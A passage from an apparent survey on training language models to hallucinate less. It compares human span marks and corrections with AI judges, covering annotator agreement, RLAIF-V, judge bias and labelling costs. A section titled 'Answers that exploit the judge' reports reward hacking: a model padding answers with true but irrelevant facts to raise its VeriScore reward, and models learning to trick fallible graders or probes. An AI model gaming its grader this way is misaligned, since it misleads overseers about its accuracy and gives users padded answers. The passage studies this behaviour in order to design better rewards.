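In the human judgments, stepwise edits beat rankings by 169 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247. They led full rewrites by 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons and is not significant. The human judgments also don't show whether stepwise edits beat first edits, though the AI judge found a clear difference.

The models trained on revisions were also fine-tuned on the final rewrites, but this extra stage didn't help by itself. Their loss differed from the one used for rankings because CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Rankings did best with DPO, and revisions with a form of anchored preference optimization. DPO sometimes collapsed on stepwise edits, as it can when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical.

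A more serious gap is that the experiment didn't include a model trained on revisions Llama made without human marks, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from letting a model revise its work. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the marks matter, since LLaVA-1.5 learned almost nothing from rewrites made without the detector's findings.

CH-Wang and colleagues also measured general preference, not hallucination. Annotators could tick 19 reasons for disliking a span, of which only three concern wrong facts or misused sources. The gains in Elo could have come entirely from improvements on the other 16, which include wordiness, tone and lack of depth. The study also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

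### What 44 seconds per pair means

Ranking two responses took annotators 419 seconds on average, and the full procedure with marks and reasons took 455 seconds, about 9% more. The extra 36 seconds is too little time for about ten marks and 40 ticked reasons per pair of responses, so the marking probably replaced some of the thought that a ranking requires. Marking adds little time only if the annotator would have to study the responses closely anyway.

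CH-Wang and colleagues compare this 9% increase in time with the rise in Elo from 1612 for full rewrites to 1634. But full rewrites need the same marks, so the extra time should be compared with the gain over rankings, from 1465 to 1634.

A ranking yields one training pair. The full procedure yields the ranking and 4.7 edits for each of the two responses, or $1+4.7+4.7=10.4$ pairs. It takes 455 seconds, so each pair takes $455/10.4$, or about 44 seconds, compared with 419 seconds for a ranking alone.

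However, ten pairs from two responses carry less information than ten pairs from different prompts. They share a request, a document, an annotator and most of their text, so an annotator's odd taste or a misreading of the document affects all of them. Stepwise edits also overlap directly, because the preferred response in one pair is the rejected response in the next. With $h$ as in the DPO loss, the differences add up to

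$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[h(a^{i+1})-h(a^i)\big]=h(a^n)-h(a^0).$$

At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight. The gradients from all the correction steps then add up to exactly the gradient from the single full rewrite, because the terms for the intermediate versions cancel. The two kinds of data affect training differently only later, as the weight on each pair shrinks at its own rate. The anchored loss adds terms that don't cancel, but the two gradients still overlap.

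A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this could matter. If any two of $m$ observations have a correlation of $\rho$, then for estimating an average they are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With no correlation, 10.4 pairs count in full and cost 44 seconds each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.8 pairs, at about 250 seconds each. With a correlation of 1, they are worth a single pair at 455 seconds, slightly more than a ranking.

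Nobody has measured this correlation, but the reduced sample in the table gives an indication. Going from 277 stepwise pairs to 1,303 raised the Elo score by only 14 points, an expected win rate of 52%. Most of the benefit came from the kind of pair rather than the number. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and the same caution applies to RLHF-V's comparison of 200 corrected responses with 2,200 rankings.

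### Agreement on facts and on taste

Finer labels help only if they are right, and a common test is whether two people give the same ones. Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is, since two annotators who call nearly everything correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more annotators. In *SpanUQ* (2026), people judged 2,000 highlighted spans and agreed with an automatic label on 89.4% of them. The kappa was only 0.618, because chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

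CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators label the same 100 items. Agreement was moderate on which response was better (kappa of 0.47) and negligible on exact spans. The annotators could have marked different spans without contradicting each other, because nobody had asked them to mark every flaw, and one might have accepted a mark that another made.

In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, without correction for chance. Since 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination, the response figure corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8 if both annotators flagged responses at about that rate. The span figure can't be corrected in the same way because RAGTruth doesn't explain how spans were matched.

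Other studies of factual labels vary widely in the text they cover and how it was labeled. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had three people mark the smallest wrong spans in summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) covers answers based on supplied arguments. *FaithBench* (2024) covers summaries and has separate labels for borderline cases. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators compared each response with a verified answer.

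| Study | Judgment on each response or pair | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues (2025) | Which of two responses is better | 0.47 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues (2023) | Any hallucination | 0.39 (summaries) to 0.55 (restaurant descriptions) |
| *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors* | Any hallucination | 0.60 |
| *FaithBench* | Any clearly unwanted hallucination | 0.68 |
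| *RAGTruth* | Any hallucination | About 0.8 (estimated) |
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Any hallucination, given a verified answer | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The studies can be ranked only approximately because their measures and error rates differ, but the lowest agreement figures for facts are no higher than the figure for preferences. Agreement seems to depend on whether annotators have something definite to compare the response with. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators saw an original text beside an edited version, and average kappa was 0.83. Borderline cases lowered agreement in FaithBench, from 0.75 on clearly consistent and clearly unwanted text to 0.58 when annotators' "questionable" labels were counted as a separate class.

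Wu and colleagues provide a better comparison, because the same workers judged the same answers. The workers agreed about facts in 92% of sentences and about relevance in 83% of sentence parts. Given the error rates in the training labels, these figures correspond to a kappa of at most 0.82 for facts and about 0.66 for relevance. Wu and colleagues also report that the workers agreed more on every kind of error than on rankings, though they give no figure for rankings. So within a single task, people appear to agree more easily on facts than on taste.

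Exact boundaries are harder in both cases. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an expert and a reviewer had a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer was wrong and a character-level F1 of 0.88 on the spans. But the reviewer was checking the expert's marks, which makes agreement more likely than if each had marked the answers independently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap of only 0.36 when people marked translation errors in separate rounds. Overlap can also be low when annotators agree on the error, as when one marks the bridge date narrowly and another marks it widely.

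Some human marks are wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets with human-marked spans and tested GPT-5 mini on them. The model's marks overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human ones. A second model, GPT-5.4, classed 64% of the other 2,524 as human labelling errors, which would be about 16% of all the human marks. No person checked this, and a model from the same family may make the same mistakes as the first. But in BALTO's label-noise test, both missed errors and false marks lowered the trained model's score, so even an error rate below 16% could matter.

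A second annotator improves accuracy but roughly doubles the cost of checking. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained annotators labelled sentences with about 77% accuracy individually and 89% where two agreed. When annotators disagree, a project can pay for a third opinion, as RAGTruth's developers did, or record the disagreement. Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of answers in 14 languages, records it by keeping one set of spans that at least one annotator marked and another that more than half marked (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). A training loss could use this information to penalize disputed words less.

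### Choosing between a label, a mark and a correction

A response-level label is enough when an answer is short and can be compared with a verified one. Annotators then agree almost perfectly, and marking the location of an error would add little because most of the answer is either right or wrong. The label is also enough when training only needs to sort whole answers into better and worse. It works badly when answers are long and nearly all of them contain some error.

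A sentence label, which falls between the two extremes, may lose very little. Gunjal and colleagues found that few sentences in their image descriptions were only partly wrong, so they could merge their finer marks into sentence labels with little added noise. A sentence label suits the bridge answer less well, because most of its faulty sentence is not wrong.

Marks are worth collecting when annotators already have to read long answers closely, because marking adds little time. They suffice without a human correction when the error only needs to be deleted. They can also suffice when the model can correct the marked error itself, as with a date that appears in a supplied document. This doesn't always work, and GPT-4V had mixed success with Fu and colleagues' marks.

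A person should write the correction when the answer needs a fact that the model rarely produces and can't look up reliably. The annotator has usually found the right fact while checking, so typing it takes little time. The replacement should normally be as short as the error, which keeps the rest of the text in the model's own words. A longer rewrite is justified when later sentences depend on the mistake.

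Complete answers written by people take the most time, about 15 minutes each in the dataset that Wu and colleagues used. They fine-tuned one model on all 3,853 human-written training answers, which took about 960 hours to write. Their fine-grained method used 1,000 of those answers and marks on about 2,800 other answers, which took about 530 hours in total. The model trained with this method made fewer factual errors than the first.

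## AI feedback in place of human corrections

People need minutes to label an answer, while an AI judge can do it in seconds. Several methods described above, including Mask-DPO and BALTO, train on AI labels. Their results show that training on these labels can reduce hallucinations, but not how human labels would have compared, because no one trained a second copy of the model on human labels.

A fair test would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts, responses and loss. People would label the responses for one copy and an AI judge would label them for the other, using the same unit and format. To compare corrections, people and an AI model would have to correct the same responses. People, or a judge that played no part in training, would then score both copies. Researchers should also state whether they hold the number of labels or the spending equal, since the same money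 buys far more AI labels than human ones. None of the training studies described so far meets all these conditions, though RLAIF-V comes closest.

### How RLAIF-V makes preference pairs

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained vision-language models without human labels or a commercial judge. The model being trained first answers a prompt about an image several times, with the same settings but different random seeds. The responses in later pairs tend to share a style because they come from the same model.

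A small language model splits each response into claims, leaves out opinions, and turns every claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model, the labeller, looks at the image and gives a probability to "yes" and to "no". If $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the claims in response $y$, its score is

$$S(y)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_i)>p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\big],$$

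which is minus the number of claims that the labeller rejects. Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, and the researchers keep at most two random pairs per prompt. Since a response with few claims has fewer chances of an error, they also drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short, so that the preferred and rejected responses differ by less than one word on average.

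Plain DPO then trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round. Training runs for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. RLAIF-V thus detects errors in single claims but assigns credit to whole responses, without anyone writing corrections.

Asking the labeller about one claim at a time worked much better than asking it for one overall score per response, which Yu and colleagues tested in a separate comparison. After training on overall scores, 53.1% of the model's responses on Object HalBench were faulty, compared with 54.5% before training and 20.6% after training on claim-by-claim checks. Human evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the pairs built from overall scores and 96.7% of those built from claims.

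These agreement figures are less precise than they look. Evaluators counted a pair as correct if the preferred response was at least as good as the other, so ties count as agreement. If a third of the pairs were ties, a labeller that chose at random would also reach 66.7%. Both figures are also consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs (20/30 and 29/30). If the sample was that small, the 95% interval for the higher figure would run from about 83% to 99%.

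### RLAIF-V's results

The best evidence comes from MHumanEval, where people score the responses. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 on labels from a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT, and trained OmniLMM on labels from a copy of itself that had not had the feedback training.

| Model | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) | MHumanEval, faulty responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, untrained | 54.5 | 67.1 |
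| LLaVA 1.5 7B after RLAIF-V | 10.5 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, its labeller | 12.6 | 53.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B, untrained | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B after RLAIF-V | 4.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 |

LLaVA's relative improvement was 81% on the automatic test, Object HalBench, and 34% when people did the scoring. Object HalBench covers only common objects, so it misses other errors that remained. Both models still improved considerably in the human evaluation, and LLaVA ended up with fewer faulty responses than its labeller. This is possible because answering a yes/no question about one detail is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake.

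The results provide less evidence about whether the answers lost detail. On the researchers' own benchmark, GPT-4 rated LLaVA's answers better overall than GPT-4V's in 22.5% of cases after training, up from 16.2%. This is evidence against a severe loss of content, but there is no measure of how many objects the descriptions covered.

### AI labels against human corrections

Yu and colleagues also trained LLaVA 1.5 on human-corrected pairs from the RLHF-V dataset and compared the result with RLAIF-V on the same prompts. In a third version, they kept LLaVA's own rejected responses but used the human-corrected responses as the preferred ones.

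| Preferred response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) | Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction of another model's answer | That model's original answer | 28.5 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA's own answer, chosen by AI | LLaVA's own answer | 10.1 | 80.1 |
| Human correction of another model's answer | LLaVA's own answer | 25.7 | 73.3 |

The first two rows differ in which models wrote the responses as well as in who judged them, so they don't show a clear advantage for AI feedback. None of the human-corrected responses came from LLaVA 1.5. Muffin wrote 38.7% of them, an older version of LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest.

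The third row suggests that who wrote the responses mattered a great deal. Replacing only the preferred responses raised the share of faulty responses by 15.6 points, which is 85% of the gap between the first two rows. People had checked and corrected the replacement text, so inaccuracy is unlikely to be the reason. A more plausible reason is that LLaVA would rarely have written such text itself. This fits the results of ViPSy, in which LLaVA learned most from its own descriptions.

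The researchers attribute the weak result of the human data to differences in the models' typical mistakes. Across types of question, Muffin's hallucination scores were negatively correlated with LLaVA 1.5's. But in their own experiments, pairs sampled from OmniLMM reduced hallucinations in LLaVA 1.5 and several other models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. So the unfamiliarity of another model's text cannot be the whole explanation either.

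The experiment shows that AI labels on a model's own answers can work better than human corrections of other models' answers. Testing whether human judgment itself adds anything would require people to correct LLaVA's own responses. The result is still useful to developers because a new model needs new labels, and an AI judge can supply them much faster than people can.

### Checking against a source or against the world

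AI judges that are given a source document do well in some tests but not in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, asked GPT-4 to compare each sentence of a summary with its source. On SummAC, a public collection of 1,700 human-labelled examples, 89.6% of the summaries it flagged were faulty (precision), and it caught 74.3% of the faulty ones (recall). On Microsoft's internal set of 1,400 summaries, precision was only 60.4% and recall 66.2%. BALTO's judge had a precision of 81.3% on false claims, which is between GPT-4's two precision scores.

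The quality of AI feedback also depends on the information the model is given. GPT-4 can compare answers about an image from a written description alone, much as it used image annotations to label data for HSA-DPO. For their own benchmark, Yu and colleagues gave it descriptions that averaged 706 words and that people had corrected and verified. People agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts. On the older MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 is given a list of objects and one human answer, they agreed with 85 of 100. Both figures may be too high because people were reviewing verdicts that GPT-4 had already given. When GPT-4V looked at the images directly, it often misjudged which objects were there and how many.

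A judge that checks facts about the world must also find the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that extracts claims from ChatGPT answers and looks for factual errors. When people independently assessed the claims, they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

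The 75% agreement is hard to judge without the error rate among the checked claims. The card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims in ordinary ChatGPT traffic as wrong, depending on the model. If the checked claims had been typical and people had flagged no more of them than the grader did, 25% disagreement would require that the two almost never flagged the same claim. The sample probably contained many more doubtful claims than ordinary traffic, in which case agreement on ordinary answers would be higher.

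A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions of that model, again relied on a grader with web access. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, but it includes no new comparison of the grader with people.

When an AI judge disagrees with people, the people are sometimes wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 20 summaries and counted 11 errors by humans and nine by GPT-4. Since these add up to 20, the humans and GPT-4 had apparently disagreed on every summary examined.

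| Who flagged the summary | Cases | Flag was right | Flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| People only | 6 | 5 | 1 |

People mostly missed errors, while GPT-4 was more likely to raise false alarms. The sample is too small to show which was more accurate overall, but like OpenAI's inspection, it suggests that a judge's agreement with a single human annotator can understate the judge's accuracy.

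### Errors that the judge and the model share

An AI judge cannot teach a model to avoid a mistake that the judge also makes. The two may share errors, such as a false date, because models learn from overlapping text. The risk is greatest when a model judges itself, as in RLFH. Self-judging can still help, as OmniLMM's improved scores from human evaluators show, because a model often recognises errors that it would make when writing. But training cannot remove the errors that the model fails to recognise, and a test with the same judge will not reveal them.

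The detector that Wang and colleagues built for Microsoft shows how this can distort a test. Its final version was trained on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. When GPT-4 checked the detector's findings in live traffic, it judged more than 80% of them correct. When a person checked 25 findings on a separate test set, 15 were correct (60%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 77%). The different texts used in the two checks may explain part of the gap, but a gap would also be expected if the detector had learned GPT-4's mistakes, since GPT-4 would then confirm them.

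Giving the judge outside evidence reduces this risk. For two public tests in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used its o3 model as the grader, although o3 was one of the models under test. The grader could look up each claim on the web, so it did not have to rely on the memory that had produced the answer. It could still misread a page the same way the answering model had, or trust the same unreliable website.

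### Random mistakes and biased ones

Two judges with the same accuracy can have very different effects on training. Suppose a judge puts a share $\varepsilon$ of preference pairs in the wrong order, entirely at random. If a correctly ordered pair contributes an update $g$ at the start of DPO training, a reversed pair contributes $-g$, and the average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)g-\varepsilon g=(1-2\varepsilon)g.$$

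When 10% of pairs are reversed, the average update still points in the right direction and keeps 80% of its strength. Some extra data can make up for the lost 20%.

Now suppose the judge is still right on 90% of pairs, but its mistakes are all of one kind. It has learned from a popular website that the bridge opened in 1932. Every pair that differs only in this date then trains the model toward the wrong year, and more such pairs reinforce the error.

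Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Min and colleagues' weighting of TokenHD's critics corrects for a weak critic, but not for a mistake that GPT-5 and o3, the models that produced the reference labels, share. The two models differ somewhat. When scored against the average of their labels on faulty Math-500 solutions, GPT-5 had an F1 of 86.7 and o3 had an F1 of 82.0.

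AI feedback can be biased about things other than facts, such as response length. The probabilities from a DPO-trained model can serve as a reward, and Yu and colleagues used them to pick the best of 64 responses by LLaVA 1.5. When they summed the token scores, the chosen responses were 7.7 words shorter than the average sample, but when they averaged the scores, the chosen responses were 3.9 words longer.

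The way a score combines claims can also introduce a bias. RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims favours short responses. Yu and colleagues also tried the share of rejected claims, which doesn't directly depend on length, but it worked much worse. People agreed with 83.3% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% for the count, and 53.4% of responses on MHumanEval were faulty, compared with 41.8%. When the score is a share, a response with two errors can still score well if it also contains many trivial true claims, and reinforcement learning can train the model to add such claims.

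### Answers that exploit the judge

Reinforcement learning shifts a model's answers toward whatever earns a higher reward. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5 system card that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the grader overrates some kind of answer.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports this in early experiments with VeriScore, an automatic checker that extracts claims and compares each with Google search results. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was nearly useless even though almost every claim in it was true.

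Their eventual reward has three parts. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which the checker supports $F$, then

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats the reference answer}].$$

The first part of the reward is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second part rewards detail. For the third, a judge compares the answer with the reference model's answer on general quality and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

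The added 1 has a side effect. A single correct claim earns only 0.5, while 30 correct claims earn 0.97, so even the first part on its own doesn't favour extremely short answers. Suppose the model considers adding a claim that has a probability $q$ of being supported. The expected precision score rises if

$$\frac{F+q}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad q>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

When 20 of 29 claims are supported, adding any claim with more than a 67% chance of being right raises the score, whatever its subject. General facts about immigration law are more likely to meet this threshold than details of one lawyer's career.

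The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and tested the models on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
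| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although researchers usually expect such a reward to produce short answers with little detail. However, the answers had a lower win rate when GPT-4o judged them. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate further. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant, a problem that checking precision and counting facts would not have revealed.

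Rewarding relevance brought the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Longer training might still bring padding back, because the evaluation scores suggest that padding would increase the reward. On those scores, the model trained for precision and detail would receive about $0.745+0.1\times0.369=0.782$ under the reward for precision and relevance, while the model trained on that reward would receive $0.681+0.1\times0.544=0.735$. The training judges differed from the evaluation judges, so the true rewards may rank the two models differently. A larger $\mu$ would reduce the advantage of padding, but the published comparison includes only 0 and 0.1.

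The final test used the original VeriScore with different models for extracting and checking claims, and GPT-4o instead of the training judge to assess relevance. Changing the models guards against tricks that work on only one model, but not against a weakness in the procedure itself. Because of the cost, the researchers did not have people check any answers.

Another option is an all-or-nothing reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses one, with a judge that compares each response with retrieved documents. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) calls this signal sparse but robust, since any factual inconsistency in the response incurs the penalty. Padding a response with safe facts therefore cannot hide an error. However, each extra claim adds a risk of failure, so the reward also encourages the model to make fewer claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of passing, a response with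 30 claims passes only about 55% of the time.

Publishing a count of correct claims, as OpenAI did in its chart, helps readers notice when a model's responses contain less information. The model gpt-5-main had a 26% lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but it also produced 13% fewer correct claims per response (5.9 compared with 6.8).

### Dividing the work between people and judges

People and AI judges make different mistakes, so combining them can be more accurate than using either alone. Wang and colleagues suggest having GPT-4 flag possible errors and people confirm them. Of their 20 disputed summaries, a person would review the 14 that GPT-4 flagged. If that person judged all 14 correctly, the only remaining errors would be the five that GPT-4 missed, compared with nine errors by GPT-4 alone and 11 by people alone. The review can be quick when errors are rare. On the production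 test set, the detector flagged 25 of 630 summary points, so a person could remove its ten false alarms by checking 4% of the points.

Another way to save human time is to send only uncertain cases to people. RLAIF-V's labeller already provides a measure of uncertainty, which is the gap between its probabilities for "yes" and "no". People could label the claims where this gap is small, and the AI labels would stand for the rest. This works well for random mistakes but not for errors the labeller makes confidently, such as accepting a false date it has learned, because those claims never reach a person.

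People therefore also need to check a random sample, including claims that the judge accepted. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge calls claim $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $H_i$ be the human label. If the judge labels $N$ claims and people audit $n$ of them at random, a corrected estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{audit}}(H_i-J_i).$$

The second term corrects consistent bias in the judge by measuring how far its rate differs from the human rate. If the judge and the people disagree on a share $d$ of claims and $N$ is large, the standard error is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Using only the audited human labels gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true error rate. With $p=10\%$ and $n=200$, the human labels alone have a standard error of 2.1 points. A judge that disagrees with people on 4% of claims reduces this to 1.4 points, while one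 that disagrees on 25% raises it to 3.5. AI labels therefore make the estimate more precise only if the judge and people disagree on less than about 9% of claims.

An estimate like this corrects the reported error rate but not the training labels. To improve the labels, the audit has to identify which kinds of claim the judge gets wrong. Rare kinds may need a separate sample, as the checks on DOPA's rare objects showed.

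People can also correct the reference description instead of the responses. For their benchmark, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4V write several descriptions of each image and GPT-4 merge them. People then added details and corrected errors, and at least two graduate students verified each result. Each description supports three questions and can serve as the reference for any number of models, whereas human labels on a response apply only to that response.

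Human and AI labels can also go into the same training set. Adding the human-corrected RLHF-V pairs to the RLAIF-V pairs further reduced hallucinations on Object HalBench. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feedback are complementary, though the combined set also contained more data.

### What AI labels cost

For LLaVA 1.5, Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors to collect the feedback and six hours to train the model. Collecting feedback on 16,000 prompts therefore took 384 processor-hours, including the time LLaVA took to generate responses. At an assumed price of \$2 per processor-hour, the feedback cost about \$770, or 5 cents per prompt. At the \$1.65 per question that Wu and colleagues paid their annotators, feedback on as many prompts would have cost \$26,400.

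Reinforcement learning needs more judging, because the judge has to score new responses throughout training. Checking facts against the open web is especially slow. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reduced this to less than five seconds by sending requests in parallel. It ran the checker on 32 H100 processors, as many as it used to train the model.

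The researchers sampled four responses to each of about 3,900 prompts, so the judge scored roughly 15,700 responses. Checking one response takes five seconds on 32 processors, which costs about 9 cents at \$2 per processor-hour. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VeriScore needed an average of 33 searches, which would add 3 cents at an assumed \$1 per thousand. The total is about 12 cents per response, or \$1,900 for the run. The true cost could be lower, because the checker works on many responses at once, or higher, because its processors sit idle while the model trains. At the \$4 per response that the researchers cite, human verification would have cost about \$63,000, and it would have delayed every training step.

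Judging takes less work when the evidence is prepared in advance. The method in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* takes 20 hours to build checklists of facts and train reward models, but then needs no searches during reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Time one after another (seconds) | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 | 52 | 55,666 |
| VeriScore | 235 | 33 | 335,910 |
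| Checklists and reward models | 57 | 0 | 1,458 |

Computing the rewards for one training step took 127 seconds with the checklists and 1,056 seconds with FActScore. The checklists were therefore about eight times faster, although the paper gives a factor of 5.4. But a checklist can't cover everything a model might say, so it may miss an invented detail that nobody anticipated.

A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could supply a reward with even less computation. It can score every token in one pass through a model, without searches or a written verdict. CORTEX's classifier works in a similar way. But a probe's accuracy depends on the quality of its labels. If it reads the model being trained, updates may also change the activations it relies on without making the text more accurate. Using a frozen model's activations avoids that problem, though the trained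 model can still learn to write text that the probe wrongly accepts. People or a separate judge would therefore have to keep checking a sample of the answers.

AI labels can end up costing more than human labels. Wu and colleagues' human labels for about 2,800 questions had a one-time cost of roughly \$4,600. An AI judge at 12 cents per response costs as much after about 38,000 responses, or 4,800 groups of eight. A reward model trained on the human labels can score further responses at little cost, although it may need new labels as the mistakes of the model being trained change.
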